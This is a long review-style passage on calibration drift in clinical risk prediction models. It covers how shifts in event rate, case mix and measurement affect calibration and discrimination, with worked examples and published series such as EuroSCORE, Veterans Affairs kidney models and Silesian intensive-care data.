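A change in case mix can also lower the event rate without calibration drift. With 7,500 kidney patients at 2% risk, 2,250 at 10% and 250 at 50%, the event rate is 5%, the same as in the label-shift table, but the model predicts 500 events, 500 occur, and a is 0. A falling event rate is therefore poor evidence of miscalibration unless it is compared with the mean predicted risk.

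**All risks fall by a common factor on the odds scale.** The patients are the same as before, but better treatment has multiplied everyone's odds of the event by, say, 0.474. Then a is the logarithm of that factor, −0.747, and b is 1. This looks the same as label shift, but the change in the log-odds of the event rate no longer equals a, which matters for anyone who estimates a from event rates. If the 10,000 patients of year 0 keep their predictor values and their odds all fall by that factor, the event rate falls only to 5.6%, a change of −0.62 in its log-odds. The c-statistic rises slightly, from 0.79 to 0.80.

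*Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari, 2021) explains why an odds ratio calculated from average risks can understate the shift in each patient's odds, as it did in the kidney model at year 5. In the paper's example, half of the patients have a true risk of 1/10 and a predicted risk of 1/7, and the other half have a true risk of 1/2 and a predicted risk of 3/5. Every patient's true odds are two thirds of the predicted odds, but the average risks, 30.0% observed and 37.1% predicted, give an odds ratio of 0.725. Multiplying the predicted odds by 0.725 would therefore leave the predictions too high.

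Applying this criticism to all corrections based on the event rate goes a little too far. Under label shift, correcting by the odds ratio of the two event rates is exactly right for each patient, by Bayes' rule. The same correction is too small when the patients have stayed the same and their risks have fallen. A hospital can seldom be sure which has happened, so it is safer to estimate a from individual patients' predictions and outcomes.

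Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of prediction models*, found that the odds of death changed by roughly the same factor across levels of predicted risk. They used a model with 11 predictors of death within a year to study 14,857 patients admitted with heart failure to 90 Ontario hospitals in 1999 to 2001 and 2004 to 2005. For patients with the same predicted risk, the odds of death were 11% lower in the later period (95% interval 3% to 17%). The calibration slope was stable, as the coefficient on the predicted log-odds changed by only −0.007 between the periods.

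Crude mortality in that study fell only from 32.5% to 31.5%, less than the 11% would suggest, probably because the later patients were sicker. The team fitted the model to both periods together, so the study tested how stable the risks were, not how a frozen model performed.

The ranking itself gets worse when the effect of a single predictor changes. In an invented model with two yes-or-no risk factors, A and B, each factor is present in 30% of patients independently of the other. The log-odds are −3, plus 1.5 for each factor present, so the predicted risks are 4.7% with neither, 18% with one and 50% with both. The c-statistic is 0.74 as long as these risks are correct.

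If the true effect of B drops from 1.5 to 0.5, patients with only A still have a risk of 18%, but those with only B now have a risk of 7.6%. The model gives the two groups the same prediction. Patients with both factors have a risk of 27% instead of 50%. The c-statistic falls to 0.67, a is −0.46 and b is 0.67. If the effect of B had grown instead, a would have been positive.

One changed effect disturbs the ranking much less when a model has many predictors. Austin and colleagues tested whether the effect of each of their 11 predictors changed between the periods, and detected a change only for liver cirrhosis. It multiplied the odds of death by 2.98 in the earlier period and 1.12 in the later one (P = 0.027). This difference may be due to chance, since 11 independent tests of effects that never changed would produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 43% of the time.

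Stable discrimination is common but not mathematically guaranteed, and larger losses do occur. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models that estimate, before laboratory testing, whether an antibiotic will work. In 21 matched comparisons, splitting the data by date instead of at random lowered the c-statistic by 0.04 on average.

**Predictors become noisier, shifted or missing.** A model's coefficients fit the way its developers measured the predictors. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated models built with one quality of measurement and tested with another, using 2,000 patients each time and 10,000 repetitions per scenario. When a model's only predictor was measured less precisely in testing than in development, the mean c-statistic fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the median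 calibration slope was 0.38. Noise spreads the predictions out without adding information, so high predictions are partly high by chance.

When measurement became more precise, the ranking improved, with the c-statistic rising from 0.655 to 0.745. But the calibration slope was 3.1, so the probabilities were wrong. When the noise was the same in both settings, the slope stayed at 1. The change in measurement spoils calibration, so a model built on poor measurements can be well calibrated as long as they stay equally poor.

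In these simulations, random noise left a at about 0 because the simulated event rate was about 50%. For rarer events, noise raises the average prediction. If a patient's true risk is 10% and noise is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by 1, the model predicts either 23% or 4%, an average of 13.6%. In most hospital models, noisier predictors should therefore give a negative a as well as a slope below 1.

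If a new laboratory machine reads a little higher for every patient, a logistic model that uses the untransformed reading adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so the ranking doesn't change. Luijken and colleagues shifted their predictor, which had a standard deviation of 1, by 0.25. With the noise unchanged, *a* fell to about −0.15, while the slope stayed at 1 and the c-statistic at 0.70. If only some wards had the new machine, their patients would move up in the ranking, and the c-statistic would usually fall too.

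Software often records missing data as a "no". If factor B in the small model stops being recorded and is treated as absent, the c-statistic falls from 0.74 to 0.66, b is 0.92 and a is +0.60. The model predicts too few events because it scores many patients at raised risk as if they didn't have factor B.

The table collects these results for a logistic model that was correct for every kind of patient before the change.

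| What changes | Calibration-in-the-large (a) | Calibration slope (b) | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate only; predictors among events and among non-events stay the same | Change in the log-odds of the event rate | 1 | Unchanged |
| Case mix only; risk given the predictors stays the same | 0 | 1 | Lower if patients are more alike, higher if more varied |
| Everyone's odds change by a common factor; same patients | Logarithm of the factor | 1 | Nearly unchanged |
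| One predictor's effect weakens | Negative if the predictor raises risk | Usually below 1 | Lower |
| Predictors become noisier | About 0 at an event rate of 50%, negative for rarer events | Below 1 | Lower |
| A predictor that raises risk reads higher by a constant | Negative | 1 | Unchanged |
| A predictor that raises risk goes missing and counts as absent | Positive | Depends on the other predictors; 0.92 in the example | Lower |

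Three of the rows produce the pattern in the kidney example, with a below 0, b at 1 and a stable c-statistic. We cannot tell from the yearly measures alone whether events became rarer, care improved for everyone or a laboratory changed its equipment. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, argue more generally that different causes of data shift can produce the same statistical pattern and need different remedies. They also think that shifts in healthcare occur more often in combination than alone, so a real series may not match any single row.

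### Predicting from causes and predicting from effects

In the table, a change in case mix alone affects discrimination but not calibration, and a change in event rate alone does the opposite. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) proposes a rule for which pattern to expect, based on whether a model predicts an outcome from its causes or from its effects.

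Many prognostic models predict from causes, such as the age and cholesterol that contribute to a future heart attack. Diagnostic models often predict from effects, such as the chest pain and abnormal electrocardiogram produced by a heart attack already under way. Van Amsterdam uses "case mix" for the distribution of the causes, and assumes that it changes from one setting to another while the mechanism by which causes produce their effects stays the same. For a diagnostic model, a change in case mix is therefore a change in how common the disease is among patients.

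Write X for the predictors, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the model's prediction. Van Amsterdam proves two theorems.

Suppose P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, and the new population contains no kinds of patient that were absent from the original. If f(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x) for every x in the original population, the model is perfectly calibrated in the new population too. The ICI is the average over patients of the error |f(x) − P(Y=1 | X=x)|, which is zero for every kind of patient, so the ICI is zero however many patients of each kind there are.

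Suppose the event rate P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not, and both populations include patients with and without the event. Then the sensitivity P(f(X) > τ | Y=1) and the specificity P(f(X) ≤ τ | Y=0) are the same in both populations at every threshold τ, because each depends only on the distribution of predictions within one outcome group. The c-statistic is therefore also the same.

A simulation illustrates both theorems in three settings. In the diagnostic version, 20% of patients have the disease in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital. A single test result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in the diseased and 0 in the healthy. The c-statistic is 0.76 in all three settings. A model built in the screening setting and moved to the hospital predicts log-odds that are too low by ln 4, so a is +1.39.

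In the prognostic version, van Amsterdam draws each patient's true risk from a distribution that differs by setting and uses the log-odds of that risk as the single predictor. A correct model is then calibrated in every setting, but the c-statistic implied by the distributions is about 0.70 for screening, 0.65 for general practice and 0.61 for the hospital. General practice and the hospital have the same average risk, one third, and the hospital's c-statistic is lower only because its patients' risks are closer together.

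Van Amsterdam tested the theory on real models from a published review of prediction models for cardiovascular disease. The test included 1,170 validations of 342 models for which the review gave a c-statistic from both the original study and a later validation. For each validation, Van Amsterdam expressed the change in the c-statistic as a share of its original distance from 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as −20%. If the theory is right, this change should vary little for diagnostic models and more for prognostic ones. The variance was about 8.2 times larger for the prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1).

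This only weakly supports the theory. Just 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models. The comparison also did not separate sampling error, which is larger in small studies, from the rest of the variance among validations. The review contained no numerical data on calibration, so the claim that matters most for calibration drift, that calibration is more stable for prognostic models, remained untested.

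The theorems also have conditions that real models seldom meet in full.

- **Mixed predictors.** Van Amsterdam notes that diagnostic models often include age or other risk factors, which are not effects of the disease. A model for kidney injury in hospital may likewise combine a cause such as diabetes with a rising creatinine level, which may be an early sign of the injury itself. Neither theorem covers such a model. Diagnostic models for ovarian cancer show how much this can matter. In a study of 17 centres cited in the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour and 10% at other centres. The c-statistics were 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere, so discrimination was not constant.
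- **Omitted variables.** If something outside the model affects the outcome and becomes more or less common, P(Y | X) changes even though every individual's biology is the same. Van Amsterdam's example of a hidden common cause is smoking, which leads to both yellow fingers and lung cancer. If smoking habits change, a model that predicts cancer from yellow fingers can lose both calibration and discrimination.
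- **Models that were never right for everyone.** The theorem on calibration needs the prediction to be correct for every combination of predictor values, the strong calibration that Van Calster and colleagues regard as unattainable. Suppose the patients with a predicted risk of 10% are half people whose true risk is 5% and half people whose true risk is 15%. The calibration curve is perfect at 10%. If the mix later becomes 80% and 20%, the observed rate is 7%, and the model appears to have drifted although nobody's risk has changed.

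Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, give reason to doubt that prognostic models stay calibrated in practice. They predicted cancer recurrence after surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, using patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. Calibration error tended to be larger when a model moved between hospitals whose patients differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Their measure of difference included outcomes as well as predictors, so case mix alone may not be responsible. They name differences in care and unrecorded factors, such as genetic changes in the tumour, as possible causes.

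Models for surgical mortality and kidney injury are prognostic, and many of their predictors are causes of the outcome. By van Amsterdam's account, if only the recorded case mix had changed, such a model should have kept its calibration while its c-statistic changed. The original EuroSCORE did the opposite in 2010, predicting nearly twice the actual mortality with a c-statistic of 0.79. Either patients with the same recorded characteristics had become less likely to die, or hospitals had changed how they recorded those characteristics, or the model had been wrong for some of these patients all along. An ageing population with more diabetes, often the first explanation offered for drift, cannot produce that result in a model that was correct to begin with.

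## What happened to models left unchanged for several years?

In most long-running studies, an unchanged model kept ranking patients about as well as before but came to predict too many events. The size of the error varied widely. In a series of national health surveys, observed cases fell to 79% of the predicted number over eight years. Among heart surgery patients in their seventies, deaths fell to 28% of the predicted number over fifteen years. Some models barely drifted, and a few also became worse at ranking patients.

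### Heart surgery

Van Calster and colleagues (2023) summarize a study that followed the original EuroSCORE through 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, but calibration got worse. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died.

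*Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a complete national series from 2002 to 2016 and allows the same comparison for two age groups, using the logistic version of the score. The O:E ratios below are observed mortality divided by predicted mortality in the first and last year of each series.

| Patients | Observed mortality | Mean predicted risk | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, 2001 to 2011 | 4.1% → 2.8% | 5.6% → 7.6% | 0.73 → 0.37 |
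| Aged 70 to 79, 2002 to 2016 | 5.1% → 3.0% | 7.9% → 10.6% | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| Aged 80 or over, 2002 to 2016 | 8.9% → 4.4% | 14.2% → 15.0% | 0.63 → 0.29 |

In every row the O:E ratio roughly halved because mortality fell and predictions rose. For patients of all ages, if mortality had stayed at 4.1%, the rise in predictions would have lowered the ratio from 0.73 to 0.54. Among patients aged 80 or over, the mean prediction hardly changed, so nearly all of the drift came from mortality, which halved.

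In Great Britain and Ireland, predicted mortality rose as patients' risk factors in the model worsened. Their average age increased, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and fewer were having a bypass operation alone. Actual mortality would also have risen if these patients had faced the same risks as similar patients in 2001, but it fell by about a third.

The starting ratio of 0.73 is harder to interpret than the later fall. By 2001 the model's development data were about six years old and came from eight countries, so either time or place could explain why British and Irish patients were already dying less often than predicted. After 2001 the ratio halved within the same two countries, which makes time the better explanation for that fall.

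By 2016, the error was large enough to matter to individual patients. A surgeon who quoted the average prediction to patients in their seventies that year would have told them their risk of death was 10.6%, but 3.0% died.

### Kidney injury and deaths in Veterans Affairs hospitals

In a 2017 study of kidney injury, Davis and colleagues built seven models on admissions to Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, left them unchanged, and tested them on admissions from 2004 to 2012. The c-statistic stayed near 0.75. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same years, the patients became older, more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, and their use of various medicines increased.

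The fall in the event rate from 7.7% to 6.2% alone suggests a modest drift. It lowers the log-odds by 0.23, which would turn a predicted risk of 10% into an actual risk of about 8%. The true shift was probably somewhat larger, because the patients' records indicated higher risk over time. The average prediction may well have risen while events became rarer, as it did in heart surgery.

Davis also built models of death within 30 days of admission, using 2006 data, and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. The thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares the methods on this outcome and on kidney injury. All of them kept their discrimination but lost calibration, and random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regressions for both outcomes.

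For mortality, L2-penalized logistic regression drifted less than the other kinds of regression and about as little as the random forest. This method, often called ridge regression, shrinks the coefficients towards zero while fitting them.

The likely reasons for the gap between methods differed by outcome. In the kidney models, the methods began to diverge when the associations between predictors and injury changed. In the mortality models, changes in case mix affected the random forest, the neural network and the penalized regression less than the other regressions. For both outcomes, all seven methods Davis used overpredicted more as the event rate declined.

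Davis concluded that regression models need more frequent checking than machine-learning models. This is reasonable, but both comparisons come from one health system, and newer evidence is more mixed. *Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* (2026) tests several methods on an earlier group of patients and then on a later group with fewer deaths. Percutaneous coronary intervention opens a blocked heart artery through a thin tube. The intercepts of several models became slightly negative in the later group, a sign of mild overprediction. The calibration slopes of logistic regression and of ensembles, which combine many models, stayed close to 1. Those of decision trees and naive Bayes, which treats the predictors as independent, varied more.

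In that study, logistic regression was about as stable as the ensembles, and the least stable methods included machine-learning ones. Over the same period, Brier scores for deaths in hospital improved from 0.032–0.045 to 0.026–0.031, probably because deaths became rarer.

### Tooth loss, 2016 to 2024

In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze a model in 2016 and followed it for eight years. The model uses 19 characteristics, such as age, income, smoking and diabetes, to estimate whether an adult has lost six or more permanent teeth. It is an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each predictor and adds the curves up. The data came from five rounds of a national US health behaviour survey, with 2.18 million respondents in total.

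The team trained the model on 80% of the 2016 respondents and used the other 20% as the baseline. This avoids the overly favorable results of testing a model on the data used to develop it.

| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.864 | 0.850 |
| O:E ratio | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Calibration-in-the-large (a) | 0.01 | −0.36 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Brier score | 0.094 | 0.090 |

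The fall in the c-statistic is small but probably real, since the 2024 value lies below the 95% interval for 2016 (0.859 to 0.870). The change in calibration matters more, because by 2024 the actual odds of severe tooth loss were about 30% lower than the model predicted. The Brier score was slightly better than in 2016, so anyone who tracked only that and the c-statistic would have seen little to worry about.

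The share of respondents with severe tooth loss fell from 20.2% to 16.3% over these years. That change alone would have lowered a by about 0.26, but a fell by 0.37. Dividing the observed shares by the O:E ratios suggests that the average prediction stayed at around 20%, even though fewer respondents smoked and more had been to college. Other recorded characteristics must have kept the predictions from falling.

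Lam and colleagues also checked whether the effects of individual predictors had changed, by training a second model on 2024 data and comparing its curves with the 2016 curves. The curves for smoking and income had changed, but the one for body mass index had not. They tested four predictors without correcting for multiple tests, so the evidence of change is much stronger for smoking (P < 0.001) than for income (P = 0.03).

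The same 2016 model erred in the opposite direction on a national survey from 2015 to 2018 in which examiners counted the teeth. Its c-statistic was 0.868, but a was +0.47, and there were 35% more cases than it predicted. The two surveys measure tooth loss differently, and the examination survey lacked fully comparable data on several predictors, including income and smoking. Calibration therefore changed more between data sources than it did over eight years, which is a good reason to study drift within a single source.

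### Intensive care in Silesia, 2010 to 2020

A registry of intensive care units in southern Poland provides unusually direct evidence of which part of a model deteriorates over time. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) studied 25,344 admissions to 34 units between September 2010 and January 2020. The registry kept the same definitions throughout, and 43.4% of patients died in intensive care.

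The team split the admissions by date into five equal groups. They fitted a model with 37 characteristics to the first group and tested it on the second, then refitted it to the first two groups and tested it on the third, and so on. Because they refitted the model before each test, its coefficients were never more than a few years old. The design therefore shows how a model performs just after the period its data cover, and it probably understates how much a model left unchanged since 2012 would have drifted by 2020.

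The c-statistics in the four unseen periods were 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795, so discrimination improved slightly over time. The calibration slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period the recalibration intercept was −0.204, and the model predicted 44.4% mortality when 40.5% of patients died. Because mortality was this close to 50%, most predicted log-odds were near 0, so the recalibration intercept was almost the same as calibration-in-the-large.

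Predictors' effects can change while a model's ranking of patients stays stable. Liberski and colleagues tested 48 characteristics one at a time and found that the association with death changed over the years for 22 of them. The odds ratio for death among patients who arrived with circulatory failure rose from 2.99 in the first period to 4.80 in the last. For cancer patients it fell from 0.96 to 0.46, while their share of admissions rose from 4.7% to 13.5%. Only 6 of the 22 changes remained after adjustment for both other patient characteristics and which hospitals were contributing. But even within the 37-characteristic model, 15 effects changed over time, and the c-statistic did not fall.

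The evidence for drift in level is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Mortality in the five periods was 44.2%, 42.7%, 44.4%, 45.3% and 40.5%, so the only large fall came in the last period, when 15 units were contributing, compared with 29 at the start. That period also includes 756 admissions from two centres with an outcome code whose meaning the team could not confirm. The team counted these patients as survivors, which is sensible because the rest of their records are consistent with discharge in good condition.

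The result depends heavily on that choice. Without those 756 admissions, mortality in the last period would have been about 48%, higher than the 44.4% the model predicted for the whole group. The predictions for the remaining patients would also have been different, so the drift might not have disappeared. The study is better evidence for stable discrimination, which it found in all four tests, than for the size of the overprediction, which is based on only one.

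### Suicide-risk models that stayed calibrated

Models that predict suicidal behaviour from health records are the best-documented exception to the usual pattern. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, review this work before presenting their own score. (Their score, frozen in 2015, drifted in the usual way, with c-statistics of 0.85 to 0.86 in four later surveys and too high an average risk in three of them.)

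Walker and colleagues tested suicide prediction models built on visits from 2009 to 2015 in seven American health systems. The test used about 10.8 million visits by 1.8 million patients from 2014 to 2017. Calibration remained stable, as did discrimination for suicide attempts, but discrimination for suicide deaths declined modestly.

Simon and colleagues tested a model built with data from 2009 to mid-2015 on about 13.1 million visits from late 2015 to 2019. The c-statistic was between 0.840 and 0.849, compared with 0.851 originally, and calibration was similar. Building a new model every year had no consistent advantage. In adolescents, Penfold and colleagues found almost identical discrimination for an existing model, a recalibrated model and a new model across 1.4 million outpatient visits by 256,823 patients.

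Part of the explanation may be that these tests ended only two to four years after the development data did. EuroSCORE's O:E ratio fell by almost 7% a year. A drift that fast would have cut the ratio by about a quarter in four years, which would be hard to miss in 13 million visits. The kidney models drifted much more slowly. At their pace, the odds would have changed by only about 10% in four years, which could easily be mistaken for stable calibration. So the suicide studies rule out a fast drift but not a slow one.

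A different suicide model did produce miscalibrated probabilities. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* covers 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients, made as they came in for care. Ma and colleagues note that the miscalibration appeared early and that logistic recalibration corrected it. Because it appeared so early, it is poor evidence of drift and more likely reflects the move from development data to live use.

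### Models that lost their ranking

Some frozen models also lost discrimination. Researchers trained several cardiovascular models on patients whose follow-up began before 2000 and tested them on patients who entered in each year from 2000 to 2010. Every model's c-statistic fell as the gap between training and testing grew. Some models' calibration curves also moved well away from the diagonal.

This goes against the simple version of the pattern, in which a model still ranks patients correctly and only its probabilities become inaccurate. Van Amsterdam's argument that a change in case mix should alter the c-statistic of a prognostic model makes it less surprising. Later patients may simply have been more alike, though the old predictors may also have become less predictive.

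In the worst case, a sepsis model's c-statistic fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade of data. At that level the model ranks patients little better than chance, and correcting its probabilities could not make it useful. Yang, Karstens and colleagues report this result in *AI Gone Astray*, where they used MIMIC-IV, a public set of hospital records, to imitate the commercial prediction tools of two companies, Dascena and Epic.

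Three models of outcomes after surgery fall somewhere in between. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) follows models of death, hospital readmission and pneumonia from 2014 to 2023. Accuracy and calibration got worse in all three, most of all for readmission. A monitoring system updated each model whenever its calibration got worse, which happened twice for the mortality model, four times for the pneumonia model and six times for the readmission model over those ten years. The three models covered the same kind of patients over the same years, so how fast a model gets worse evidently depends a lot on what it predicts.

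### EuroSCORE II in Bogotá

A model can also be badly calibrated for years without drifting. Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, studied 1,486 heart operations at a hospital in Bogotá, 2,600 metres above sea level, between January 2019 and February 2026. EuroSCORE II predicted that 3.1% of the patients would die, and 7.9% did. The c-statistic was 0.736. The calibration slope was 1.04, so the spread of the predictions was about right, but a was 1.03, so the odds of death were 2.8 times what the model predicted.

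| Year | Operations | Deaths | Mean predicted risk | O:E ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 236 | 11 | 2.5% | 1.89 (1.04 to 3.41) |
| 2020 | 272 | 23 | 4.1% | 2.08 (1.38 to 3.13) |
| 2021 | 227 | 24 | 4.4% | 2.41 (1.62 to 3.60) |
| 2022 | 167 | 21 | 2.9% | 4.33 (2.82 to 6.63) |
| 2023 | 194 | 15 | 2.7% | 2.86 (1.73 to 4.75) |
| 2024 | 187 | 14 | 2.8% | 2.71 (1.61 to 4.58) |
| 2025 | 187 | 9 | 2.3% | 2.11 (1.10 to 4.05) |

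Every year the model predicted too few deaths. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) more than doubled in the three years to 2022, but by 2025 it was almost back where it began. Researchers who stopped in 2022 could easily have concluded that the model was drifting rapidly. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues tested for a trend and estimated that the ratio rose by 4% a year (P = 0.42), but 117 deaths were too few to detect a slow drift. A rise of 4% a year, if it were real, would add up to more than 25% over six years.

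The gap between predicted and actual deaths was large from the first year, so it mostly reflects the setting. The team lists altitude, the high share of urgent operations (81%), delays in getting to surgery, and local care as possible reasons, but its data cannot separate their effects. A score from the American Society of Thoracic Surgeons ranked patients by risk better (c-statistic 0.815) but underestimated deaths even more (O:E ratio 2.72 for the operations it covers).

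The oldest score, the additive (points-based) EuroSCORE from 1999, misleadingly looked best. Its O:E ratio was 1.50 overall, 0.93 in 2019 and 1.07 in 2025. Elsewhere it usually predicts too many deaths, because surgery has become safer since the 1990s, but in Bogotá higher local mortality partly cancelled that error. Its calibration slope of 1.94 shows that it assigned far too little risk to the sickest patients. Iacobescu and colleagues explain that a logistic version followed in 2003 to address this problem.

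Differences between places can be larger than any change in the yearly series above. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model of in-hospital death from Covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled O:E ratio was 0.65, with a 95% prediction interval (the range to expect in a new cohort) of 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that finds its model miscalibrated therefore needs its own early results to tell whether the model has drifted or was miscalibrated there from the start.

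### Why prognostic models drifted

EuroSCORE and the Veterans Affairs models are among the best-known examples of calibration drift. According to van Amsterdam's theorem, prognostic models like these would stay calibrated if only the case mix changed. The theorem also assumes that patients with the same characteristics keep the same risk and that the model was initially correct for all of them. Both assumptions can fail, and each failure contributes separately to the error.

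Let m(x) be the model's prediction for patients with recorded characteristics x, let r₀(x) be their actual risk when the model was built, and let rₜ(x) be the actual risk of such patients in year t. Averaging over the patients of year t:

mean predicted risk − mean actual risk = mean of [m(x) − r₀(x)] + mean of [r₀(x) − rₜ(x)]

The equation is exact because r₀(x) cancels on the right. The first bracket is misfit, the model's initial error for each kind of patient. In the development data, a logistic regression's overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, so they can go unnoticed. If the mix of patients changes, they may no longer cancel. The second bracket is the fall in baseline risk, meaning the fall in risk among patients with the same predictor values. Van Amsterdam's conditions are that m(x) = r₀(x) for every x, which makes the first bracket always zero, and that risk at each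 x has not changed, which makes the second zero.

An invented model with one predictor illustrates both parts. Suppose the risk of death rises with a patient's number of chronic conditions but levels off at two. A logistic regression that gives each extra condition the same effect on the log-odds cannot level off. Fitting it to the 10,000 patients in the development column gives the predictions below. In the later period, the patients have more conditions, and better care has halved everyone's odds of death.

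| Chronic conditions | Patients, development | Patients, later | Actual risk, development | Model's prediction | Actual risk, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 5% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 10% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 500 | 2,000 | 10% | 15.0% | 5.3% |

In the development data, the average prediction and the actual death rate are both 5.05%. Later, the average prediction rises to 7.1% while the death rate falls to 3.4%. The c-statistic drops only from 0.67 to 0.65, so the model still ranks patients by risk almost as well as before. The EuroSCORE series shows the same pattern.

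If the later mix of patients had faced the old risks, 6.5% would have died, so misfit accounts for 0.6 of the 3.7 percentage points of error. Nearly all of the misfit comes from patients with three conditions, whose risk the regression had overstated from the beginning, when there were only 500 of them. The fall in baseline risk accounts for the other 3.1 points.

A random forest could learn from the same data that patients with three conditions have a 10% risk, because it estimates risk from groups of similar patients and does not assume a straight line on the log-odds scale. Its misfit would be close to zero whatever the later mix, but it would still predict a 6.5% risk when 3.4% of patients died. Davis likewise found that random forests were less sensitive to case mix and that all the models overpredicted as events became rarer. The penalized regression may have been protected more crudely,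 by smaller coefficients that make predictions rise more slowly as patients get sicker.

The mortality models are the best evidence that model misfit matters in practice. If every method had predicted risk correctly for every kind of patient, a change in case mix could not have worsened the calibration of any of them, and the regressions would have drifted no more than the forest.

Even so, falling baseline risk probably explains more of the overprediction than misfit does in most of these series. Misfit alone can make predictions too high as patients get sicker, but the death rate would normally rise too, only by less. In heart surgery the death rate fell, and among patients aged 80 or over it halved while the average prediction barely changed.

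Two studies measured the fall in risk more directly by adjusting for patient characteristics. In the Silesian registry, patients in the last period had 18% lower odds of death than similar patients in the first. In the Ontario heart failure study, Austin and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 11% lower in the later period for patients with the same predicted risk.

Adjustment can account only for what the hospital has recorded. If staff start recording diabetes they would once have missed, patients with recorded diabetes will be healthier on average than before, so their measured risk will fall even if care has not changed. The model will also predict higher risk for the newly recorded patients, although they are no sicker. Both changes lower the O:E ratio, so even a well-measured fall in baseline risk may partly reflect a change in record-keeping.

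## What changes in care, records and use move the probabilities?

In the heart surgery series, patients with the same recorded characteristics became less likely to die, which probably explains most of the overprediction. Better care is the obvious reason. The risk for patients who look the same in the records can also change when doctors search harder for a disease, admit different people or write down different things. A model in daily use can also change outcomes by prompting doctors to act.

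*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects published cases in which researchers tried to explain a model's miscalibration. Four of those explanations follow.

| What changed or differed | What the model predicts | Predicted risks were |
|---|---|---|
| More people took statins and blood pressure drugs | Chronic cardiometabolic disease within seven years | Too high |
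| Prostate biopsies took 12 samples instead of 6, and pathologists graded more cancers as high-grade | Prostate cancer | Too low |
| Intensive care units had different admission policies and sedation practices | Delirium in intensive care | Too high |
| Clinics noted a family history of cancer only when it was striking | Prostate cancer | Too low |

These cases are limited evidence about drift because most of them compare patients from different places or different kinds of study, and the researchers proposed their explanations after seeing the error. The cases show which causes are plausible but give little idea of how much each contributes in one hospital over ten years.

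### Better treatment and prevention

The cardiometabolic model, developed on data from 1989 to 2005, predicted more disease than occurred when Rauh and colleagues tested it on 2004 to 2012 data from AusDiab, an Australian population study. In the later period, more people were taking statins to lower cholesterol and antihypertensives to lower blood pressure, so a person of a given age and weight probably had a lower risk than a similar person in the 1990s.

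Drugs may not account for all of the error, because AusDiab also defined cardiovascular disease differently from the development data. A narrower definition would count fewer cases and make the model appear to overestimate risk even if nobody's health had improved.

More prescribing can also push predictions up. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* notes that prediction models commonly estimate the effect of antihypertensives in the wrong direction, treating their use as a risk factor. This is probably because people who take them already had high blood pressure. If doctors then start prescribing the drugs to people at lower risk, such a model will raise the new users' predicted risk while the drugs lower their actual risk.

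Risk can also fall without changes in medical care. A widely used American model for cardiovascular events overpredicted risk in a more recent population study, and the study's investigators suggested that differences in how much salt and trans fat people ate might partly explain this.

### Diagnosis and record-keeping

Changes in diagnosis can make a model underpredict. PCPTRC, a calculator for prostate cancer risk, underestimated risk for patients in both North America and Europe. Standard practice for prostate biopsy had moved from taking six needle samples of tissue, called cores, to taking twelve. Twelve cores will find some small tumours that six would have missed, so some men who would have been recorded as having no cancer are now recorded as having it, even though their disease is the same.

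Pathologists had also changed how they graded tumours, which made high-grade cancer more common in recent data. A model that predicts high-grade cancer would therefore underpredict the risk even if urologists still took six biopsy cores.

The same calculator was also affected by how one of its predictors, family history, was recorded. Its developers used data from a screening trial that required every participant to give a family history. Research protocols tend to count even an unimportant cancer found late in life in a grandparent or an uncle, whereas doctors in ordinary clinics tend to note family history only if it is remarkable, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative at a young age. A "yes" in a clinic's records therefore indicates a higher risk than a "yes" in the trial.

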